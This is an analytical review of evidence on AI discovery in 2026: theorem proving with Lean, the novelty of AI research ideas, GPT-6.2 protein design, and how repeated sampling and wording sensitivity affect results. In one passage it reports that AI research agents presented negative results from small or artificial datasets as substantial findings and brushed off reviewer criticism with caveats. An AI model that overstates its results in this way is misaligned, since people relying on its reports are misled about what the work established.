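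Gowers's broader explanation is harder to test. Alpöge's guidance may have provided the "nose" for the Riemann hypothesis, but such guidance doesn't explain results that came from a single prompt. The models behind those results may have learned to recognise promising ideas or may have made a huge number of attempts, and a finished proof doesn't show how many failures came before it.

Readers also cannot tell from a proof whether an impressive idea came from the model or from an obscure paper. Gowers suggests giving carefully chosen problems to weaker models that have seen less of the mathematical literature. He says a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would convince him that models had cleared the hurdle. The 2016 proof far surpassed all earlier bounds with an unexpected method, which other mathematicians quickly understood and applied elsewhere. The Unique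 Games proof may be as surprising, but mathematicians will have to digest it before anyone can say whether its method is as easy to understand and apply elsewhere.

### Breadth, and theorems without understanding

Some evidence supports the view that the models' advantage lies in memory and breadth rather than intelligence. The unit distance proof connected two fields that few people know equally well, and the Riemann proof drew on more number theory than most specialists ever learn. But memory alone can't explain these proofs. A library contains the same techniques, and someone still has to pick a few out of thousands and make them work together. If a model can do this because of its breadth, then breadth is part of how it makes discoveries.

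Another objection is that proving a theorem is not the same as understanding it. The mathematician David Bessis argues in *Mathematica* (2024) that mathematics is mainly a way of developing human intuition, and that formal proofs serve this purpose. On this view, 17 million lines of code could settle whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and still leave most of the mathematics to do.

Five days before OpenAI's announcement about fluids, Tao (2026) raised the more specific worry that a mainly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of new ideas. He thought the problem had little direct practical importance, since engineers and weather forecasters could already simulate fluids well, and that its value lay largely in what people would develop while trying to solve it.

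This didn't happen with the unit distance proof, whose ideas people quickly extended. The case of the six-dimensional sphere is less encouraging. Quanta Magazine reports that the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called the nearly 100-page paper that Alpöge wrote with Claude "so poorly written". These objections concern a result's value to mathematicians, not whether it was already in the training data.

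### How the results changed forecasts

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, changed his mind because of this record. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described himself as "moderately bearish" about the short term. He argued that AI companies were training particular skills into their models one at a time, which would make little sense if the models were about to learn as people do.

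In a later conversation with Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, Patel asked whether finding new proofs amounts to general intelligence. They also discussed how it may take as long as a century to find out whether a new concept was a good one. Training can reward a model for proving a theorem, because a proof assistant can check the proof immediately, but there is no comparable reward for inventing a useful concept.

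On 13 November 2026, a week before the Riemann proof, Patel announced a new forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason.

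The record is a good reason to distrust claims that some kind of mathematics is years out of reach. Litt said in an interview with Epoch AI that the models were "just not that good" at number theory, which was fair at the time. The record is a weaker basis for predictions about other fields, because few of them have a tool like Lean for checking results.

### What remains of the pattern-matching argument

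The unit distance proof shows that joining known patterns can produce a discovery, unless the model did more than join patterns. If it did more, the premise that models only recall and join patterns is false for that model. In either case, the conclusion that language models can't discover anything is false.

The premise that more training and longer reasoning don't change how a model works is harder to assess, because a proof doesn't show how the model found it. If the Unique Games construction is as new as Moshkovitz thinks, it is strong evidence against the premise. At the very least, the prediction some people drew from the premise, that better models would still produce no new mathematics, was wrong.

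These results don't refute the premise that accuracy depends on how common a task or answer is, because none of them tests it. A model could prove a deep theorem and still do worse on a rare cipher than on a common one. Models may also work mostly by recalling and combining what people have written. Gowers's explanation is close to this and fits much of the record. If so, recalling and combining was enough to settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

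## What follows for sciences where answers are slow to check

People needed only about a day to certify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Lean, but most sciences have no checker like Lean. A biologist who suspects that a protein slows a disease has to grow cells, wait, measure and repeat, and the answer may still be unclear. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) notes that mathematicians can check candidate solutions at negligible cost, while each test in biomedicine is "slow, costly, and partially informative".

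When Lean rejects a proof, it points to the step that fails. When a newly designed protein doesn't stick to its target, the design may be bad, the protein may have folded wrongly, or the test may have missed a weak effect. Success also proves less than it does in mathematics, where a checked proof settles the theorem. A protein that sticks to its target in a test tube may still do nothing useful in a patient.

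Studies of models' research ideas and laboratory tests of their proposals give more direct evidence about AI discovery in biology or materials science than the theorems of 2026 do.

### Ideas that look new on paper

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si and colleagues (2024) recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write research ideas and rate ideas from colleagues and an AI system, without knowing which were which. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system looked up published papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The experts rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones but slightly less feasible.

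In a follow-up a year later, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues randomly assigned ideas to 43 experts, who carried them out. Reviewers then rated the finished research. The table shows how much the average scores changed between the two stages.

| Measure | AI ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
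| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas led on effectiveness by 6.00 to 4.83 before anyone had tried them and trailed by 4.13 to 4.78 afterwards. The study shows that experts overrated the AI ideas before they were tried, but not that the ideas were worse, because the final difference was not statistically significant. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* adds that Si and colleagues ruled out one other explanation for the drop, that the people who carried out the AI ideas had made them worse by changing them.

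A reviewer who rates novelty will also miss any earlier work they don't know. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) therefore asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. The experts judged that 24 per cent of the documents either paraphrased existing work, matching its method step for step, or borrowed heavily from it. None of these documents acknowledged the source, and plagiarism detectors did not catch them.

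With only 50 documents, the true share could be from about 14 to 37 per cent. Experts who look for precursors would probably find some in people's proposals too, so we can't attribute the whole figure to the use of a model. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust novelty ratings from reviewers who have not searched for earlier work.

### Whole projects by the agents of 2026

Both sets of ideas came from models that are now old. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on complete projects. The projects addressed the central questions of two AI papers that were still unpublished, so an agent could not look up the answers. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's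 paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers failed clearly, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality, and the agents' first proposals closely resembled the directions the human researchers had taken. But the agents tested those proposals on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and presented them as substantial findings. In both cases, they gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent.

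The agents also sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents usually responded by adding caveats and continuing as before.

Two projects are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, and saw nearly all the same failures. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are newer than either model, so these results may not describe the best agents of December 2026.

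METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, reported something similar in November. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI and had its own researchers score them. The researchers considered none of the tests useful.

### Proteins from a general-purpose model

Laboratory tests are a better check than reviewers' opinions because they don't depend on how convincing a proposal sounds. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported evidence that very small proteins designed by GPT-6.2 bind, or attach, to five human proteins. Many medicines work by binding to a chosen molecule. GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' three-dimensional shapes using reasoning and ordinary computer code.

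Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that the laboratory company Onava made and tested 322 designs, of which 35, or 10.9 per cent, showed evidence of binding. The successes were spread unevenly across five targets, with 18 for one and 8, 5, 3 and 1 for the others. If Onava tested about 64 designs for each target, the success rates ranged from under 2 per cent to 28 per cent.

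GPT-6.2 designed the protein shapes, a specialised model called SolubleMPNN chose a chain of amino acids meant to fold into each shape, and two other specialised models selected the candidates to test. The 10.9 per cent success rate therefore describes the whole procedure, not GPT-6.2 alone. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), compares it with the 19 per cent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a model built for designing proteins. The comparison is rough because success depends heavily on the target.

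The GPT-6 models did much better when they started from a known structure and only had to write a new amino acid sequence for it. For one protein, 85 per cent of these designs bound their target, and for another, 62 per cent did. When the models redesigned parts of antibodies, 128 of 182 versions in one experiment and 179 of 272 in another still bound.

They were poor at the more basic task of predicting a protein's whole structure from its amino acids. OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while the specialised model ESMFold2 scored 0.93. A model can propose shapes that work without being able to predict shapes reliably, much as the taxi networks found short routes without an accurate map of Manhattan.

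These proteins are new, but doctors already use antibodies against several of the same targets, including PD-L1 and VEGF-A. The results also show only that the proteins bind to their targets. Faisal notes that OpenAI published no data on how strongly they bind, whether they have a useful effect or whether they are toxic.

### Hypotheses that experiments confirmed

The best-known case of an AI-written hypothesis that agreed with experiments dates from February 2025. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had found, but not yet published, that the pieces can use the tails of many different viruses to enter new hosts. They put the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on Gemini, and within about two days it ranked the same answer first.

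But most of the idea had already been published. A 2023 paper from the group showed that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, and the AI co-scientist had access to it. The system correctly took the remaining step, which was to suggest that the tails could also come from viruses of other species.

Other systems also do the experiments. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that studies brewer's yeast. Language models and automated reasoning help choose the questions, a robot called Eve does the experiments, and the system uses the results to decide what to try next. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made a discovery in molecular biology. *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, an article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology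 Review, reports that some observers object to giving AI the credit. They think new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing set of tools, including AI.

An announcement by a system's developers is weak evidence that a result is new, even if the experiment was sound, because an experiment can confirm a hypothesis that somebody suggested decades ago. Even Bloom had missed existing solutions to ten Erdős problems, and the biological literature is far larger than the literature on those problems.

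Frontier's *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (2026) describes a test that rules out at least some kinds of luck. OpenScientist, an open-source system, built a model that predicts people's survival from proteins in their blood, and the model also worked on a group of patients whose data the system had not seen. This shows that the pattern was real, though finding patterns in existing data is much quicker than doing new experiments.

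### Whether the gap is growing

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They consider AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what it can do. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up the search for drugs, while clinical trials still take years. They want researchers to ask how to make drug testing faster, rather than treat its present pace as fixed.

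The rejected papers and METR's useless test designs are good evidence of a gap, but results from a single year can't show that it is growing. Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, disputes that the gap will last. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (2026), he says people who expect it to last confuse being worse at something with not improving quickly. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify.

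One of Todd's examples is a benchmark of over 1,000 arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, in which models try to match experts' ratings. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. On a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16 per cent by November. Another benchmark measures "research taste" by how little computing a model needs to find a good way of training another model. Progress on this benchmark sped up around the start of 2026.

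These examples show real progress, but each benchmark's creators had to find a way to score the answers, which made the tasks easier to check. None of the tasks involves choosing a scientific question whose answer nobody will know for years. Todd concedes that research taste and conceptual reasoning may be improving more slowly than other abilities.

Todd could be right about the trend, and so could Kapoor and colleagues. According to Newsroom America, METR's original measurements showed the length of tasks that models could complete doubling every four months. Suppose the length of open-ended tasks they could complete doubled every eight months. After two years, the length would have grown 64-fold for METR's tasks and 8-fold for open-ended ones. Models would be improving very fast at open-ended work, and the gap would still be growing.

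Better judgement would also reduce the number of experiments needed. If each protein design has an 11 per cent chance of binding, independently of the others, a laboratory that tests 20 has a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. If each design has a one in a thousand chance, the laboratory must test about 2,300 to have the same chance of success.

Automated laboratories such as the one at Chalmers can test more candidates at once, but they can't make yeast grow much faster. If each round of experiments takes a month, a system can learn from its mistakes only 12 times a year, however many candidates it tests in each round. Simulation could avoid this delay where scientists trust it. But in 2025, OpenAI's *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences* described computer-only tests of protein models as "often of limited value", because a better score may not make a model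 more useful in practice. A report by MIT and Google concluded that AI has made hypotheses easy to produce and that experiments now limit the pace of research, according to 新浪网's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026).

### What the three views predict

If models only match patterns, their ideas should look better than they are, and a careful search should find their sources. The results from Si and colleagues and from Gupta and Pruthi fit this well, as does the earlier paper behind the AI co-scientist's hypothesis. But a model that could only repeat known answers should not produce new proteins that bind. Specialised models filled in and filtered GPT-6.2's designs, but they needed workable shapes from GPT-6.2 to start with.

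The gradual view predicts that models will succeed first on problems close to familiar ones. The protein results fit this prediction, since the success rate was much higher for rewriting known structures than for inventing shapes. But this is weak evidence, because inventing a shape is harder for any designer. The view also implies that newer models' ideas should lose less of their appeal once someone carries them out. Repeating the 2025 experiment with models from late 2026 would test this directly.

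If discovery comes from trying and checking, it should come first in fields where checks are quick and trustworthy, and so far it has. Models have proved famous theorems, and a laboratory test has confirmed some of their proteins, but their attempts at open-ended AI research have failed. The gradual view can also explain this order, because developers have trained models most heavily on tasks that a program can check.

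The rejected papers distinguish the two more clearly. The agents that wrote them had plenty of money left, and reviewers had correctly found many of the papers' faults, yet the agents hardly changed their approach. Good criticism was not enough, because the agents did not respond to it with different ideas.

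## Whether sensitivity to wording limits discovery

A model that gets a reworded problem wrong may be stuck, like the agents that wrote the rejected papers, or it may only need another try. Its failure supports the conclusion that it can't make discoveries only if it is stuck. Sutton's argument that an unreliable source of ideas can still make discoveries doesn't apply to a stuck model, because the argument requires at least a few of the ideas to be right.

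### Scattered and systematic failures

Suppose that a model succeeds in 5 per cent of its attempts at every problem, and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of solving a given problem at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

which is 95 per cent for 60 attempts. If something can pick out the right attempt, a model that fails 19 times out of 20 will still solve almost everything.

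Now suppose the model solves one problem in ten half the time and never solves the other nine. Its accuracy is still 5 per cent, but its coverage is 9.7 per cent after five attempts and never exceeds 10 per cent. Its failures are systematic, rather than scattered as in the first case. A benchmark that allows one attempt per problem gives both models the same score.

A model that fails on a reworded problem may fail on that wording every time or only on some attempts. Ran and colleagues compared rewording with rerunning, and their results suggest that the failures are scattered across attempts. Even if a model always fails on one wording, a person can try another. If one wording in five works, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of ten independently chosen wordings will work.

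Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, deliberately used models' sensitivity to wording. They had GPT-4o-mini write 100 solutions to each programming task in MBPP. It solved 82.1 per cent of the tasks at least once when the prompt stayed the same, and 89.9 per cent when the prompts gave varied advice on how to approach the task. Adding irrelevant text gave no gain. In a separate test, ideas about the particular problem helped more than rewordings of it. Barreto and Price did something similar when they made an unsolved Erdős problem sound easier to GPT-5.2.

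### What happens over thousands of attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. In *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), Bay and Yearick reanalysed some of those results and added data from a small Llama model. The table's last column shows what coverage would have been if every problem had been equally hard for the model.

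| Model | Test | Accuracy with one attempt | Attempts | Coverage | Coverage if all problems were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Software bugs | 15.9% | 250 | 56% | Nearly 100% |
| Gemma-2B | Programming contests | 0.02% | 10,000 | 7.1% | 86% |
| Pythia-160M | Competition mathematics | 0.27% | 10,000 | 57% | Nearly 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Competition mathematics | 27% | 256 | 88% | Nearly 100% |

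Coverage rose far above first-attempt accuracy in every row, so many of the failures were on problems that the same model solved in another attempt. Lucky guesses may account for part of the rise in mathematics, where many answers are short. But coverage stayed below the last column, which Bay and Yearick prove is an upper limit, so the failures were not spread evenly over the problems. At the extreme, Brown and colleagues found that none of the Pythia models solved any programming contest problem in 10,000 attempts. They suspect that Pythia was trained on too little code.

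Bay and Yearick also compared five separate sessions with the Llama model and found that its success rate on a given problem hardly changed. Each attempt at a problem therefore has about the same chance of success, but that chance differs greatly between problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that if enough problems have success rates close to zero, the share still unsolved after *k* attempts falls only as a power law, *k*^−α. With α = 0.25, halving that share takes 16 times as many attempts.

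Training can change these rates. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), researchers asked a model for a series of different solutions to each programming task and then trained it on them. The model solved some problems it had not solved before. This is consistent with the worry that reinforcement learning reduces the useful variety in a model's answers.

### Repeated attempts at open conjectures

These models are old, and people already knew the answers to the problems. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, tested newer models on 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which the models had to prove or disprove in Lean. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them with a budget of $50 per conjecture. Models settled roughly ten percentage points more for every tenfold increase in spending, with no clear limit up to $200.

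A good checker is not enough, however, if a model's proposals are too weak. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 much harder conjectures, which Bloom had chosen for their interest and difficulty. With $300 per attempt, an early version of GPT-6 Astra settled two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 settled none with the same budget and checker.

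The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. It settled one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and two more in one of three attempts each. All 172 of its attempts at 56 other conjectures failed. Overall, it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or 7 per cent. If every attempt had a 7 per cent chance of success, the probability of six successes in six attempts at a given conjecture would be less than one in a million.

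So failures on these conjectures are largely systematic, at least within a few attempts. But the model's successes used several different arguments. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs and three among the four proofs. One of the other conjectures dates from 1931 and concerns sets such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which every selection of numbers has a different total. Erdős thought that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra showed that it can be smaller than any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

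The results don't show how much wording matters, because each conjecture had a single Lean statement. A model may have failed on some of the 56 because of the wording or because it lacked the necessary idea. To find out, researchers could compare a model's results on each conjecture when all its attempts use one wording and when the same number of attempts is divided among ten.

### What an imperfect checker lets through

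Repeated attempts also require a way to pick out the right answer. When Llama-3-8B tried competition problems 10,000 times each, at least one attempt was right on 98 per cent of the problems. But methods of choosing an answer without a perfect checker, such as taking the most common one, were right on at most 41 per cent. If a model's most common answer is wrong, more attempts only make that answer more certain to win the vote.

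Even a fairly good checker can fail when right answers are rare. Suppose that a checker passes every right answer and a fraction *f* of wrong ones. If a fraction *p* of attempts are right, the share of accepted answers that are right is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If the checker accepts 2 per cent of wrong answers (*f* = 2 per cent) and 5 per cent of attempts are right, about 72 per cent of accepted answers are right. If only 0.1 per cent of attempts are right, that share falls to about 5 per cent. Making more attempts doesn't change either share. For 95 per cent of accepted answers to be right in the second case, the checker could accept only about one in 19,000 wrong answers.

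Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan's *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this effect in programming tasks whose tests let some faulty programs through. Programs that passed the tests were more often faulty when they came from weaker models, so some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made. If a faulty program did harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when the attempts themselves cost nothing.

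Lean almost never accepts a false proof, so it is worth making many attempts at a mathematical problem. According to *Eureka* (2026), a basic loop in which a model writes proofs and Lean checks them matched the nine successes of a more elaborate system on Erdős problems, though it cost more on the hardest ones.

### Reworded problems with Lean added

*MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines rewording with checking. One model solves a problem in ordinary language, a second writes the problem and the answer as a Lean statement, and a third tries to prove that statement. A judge, also a language model, checks that the statement matches the problem. If the proof fails, the judge decides whether the mathematics or only the Lean code needs correcting, and the system tries again.

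The researchers reworded the 30 AIME 2026 problems without changing the answers. Working alone, K2-Horizon-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, fell from 80 to 70 per cent, and a version with 375 billion weights fell from 90 to 86.7 per cent. With the full system, both scored 100 per cent on both wordings.

The losses were three problems in one case and one in the other, so they may be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of Lean, because the full system had many attempts and help from other models, while the models working alone had one attempt. But it shows that one component's sensitivity to wording need not limit what the whole system can solve.

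Lean's messages about failed proofs also seem to matter. The system solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad when it used these messages to correct its work, but only one when it instead made 8 to 16 fresh attempts at each problem. The formula for independent attempts therefore underestimates how well a system can do when it can learn from its mistakes, although the comparison covers only six problems and the corrections used a lot of extra computation.

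### When the proof is right but the statement is wrong

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement matches the original problem. When Leang and colleagues removed the judge that compares the statement with the problem, their system certified answers to 11 of the 30 AIME problems, and five were wrong. With the judge, it certified 19, all correct.

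Rewording can cause mistakes of this kind. Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, had seven models translate theorems into Lean before and after small wording changes, such as replacing "if" with "whenever". Depending on the model, only 19 to 56 per cent of the pairs of original and reworded theorems gave equivalent Lean statements. In a check on the OpenAI models, repeated requests with identical wording gave identical output, so chance doesn't explain the differences.

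The problem is less serious than these figures suggest. In most of the mismatched pairs, at least one translation was invalid code, which Lean rejects, so the model has to try again but doesn't produce a false result. When both translations were valid, they were usually equivalent.

One exception shows how subtle the remaining errors can be. A textbook exercise asks for a proof that the remainders 0 to *n* − 1 do not form a group under multiplication, which is true because every element of a group must have an inverse and 0 has none. When the exercise began "Prove that", o3 wrote a Lean statement that these *n* elements cannot form a group at all. When it began "We show that", o3 wrote that some element has no inverse under multiplication. Feng and colleagues treat the first statement as correct and the second as too weak. But the first is false, because the same elements form a group under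 addition. A model allowed to prove or disprove the first statement could have disproved it and seemed to refute the textbook.

People can reduce this risk by reading the statements. Bloom reviewed the 18 that a model had written for *FrontierMath Erdős*. Adamczewski did not review the 492 about sequences, and a second checker later rejected solutions to five of them because of defects in their Lean statements. Human wording can also be flawed. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the problem's listed wording was so vague that someone had to choose an interpretation before an AI system could prove it.

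### Long tasks with nothing to catch the error

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as agents on 50 long tasks, half in banking, consulting and law and half involving ordinary software. They removed necessary information, added irrelevant information or replaced correct information with errors. The models lost an average of 22 per cent of their score on the professional tasks and 26 per cent on the software tasks.

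These changes go well beyond rewording, so the losses are weak evidence about sensitivity to phrasing. They are more informative about what happens after a mistake. The researchers read 30 failures by DeepSeek-V4-Flash on tasks that it had completed in their original form. In 27 of them, the model never expressed doubt about its work. The most common first error was to accept a corrupted value and carry it through to the final result.

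Errors that produced no warning also did the most harm. When the researchers gave one model, Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a working tool, its success rate fell by 21 points, compared with about 5 points when they removed a tool or added a fake one. Each group had only about 20 tests, but the pattern fits the results with Lean, where a failed proof signals an error.

### Whether robust models discover more

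None of the studies cited here directly tests this by comparing models' robustness scores with the number of open problems they solve. The existing results can't easily be combined, because few models appear in both kinds of study and four of the five models on *FrontierMath Erdős* scored zero. Even a clear correlation would be hard to interpret, since a better model may do better on both measures without robustness being the cause. In *AgentPerturb*, stronger models tended to lose less performance, but the link was weak and not statistically significant.

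The indirect evidence is mixed. FunSearch made discoveries with small models from a time when leading models were sensitive to wording, which shows that robustness isn't always necessary. But only the newest of the five models solved any of Bloom's conjectures, and having a checker doesn't explain why it did better than the others.

### Choosing what to prove

The case for trying and checking starts from a problem that somebody has already chosen. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often harder than answering it. They cite Litt, who finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.

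A model can test whether a lemma helps prove a theorem by trying the proof with and without it, but the importance of a question is harder to test. Bloom calls the choice of 68 conjectures very personal and subjective, and expects that other mathematicians would choose differently. Google's model Gemini was told to choose interesting conjectures about sequences, and picked 500 from a list of 2,649. Newer models then settled many of them, but nobody knows how many matter. For almost half, the sequence's database entry lists no links or references.

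Imperfect checking is a problem when choosing questions too. If one candidate question in a thousand is worth pursuing, and a judge passes all of those and 2 per cent of the rest, about 95 per cent of the questions that pass will not be worth pursuing. Lean can reject a wrong proof in a few seconds, but a researcher may spend a year on a poor question. If the judge is a model whose verdict depends on the question's wording, a proof assistant will not expose its mistakes.
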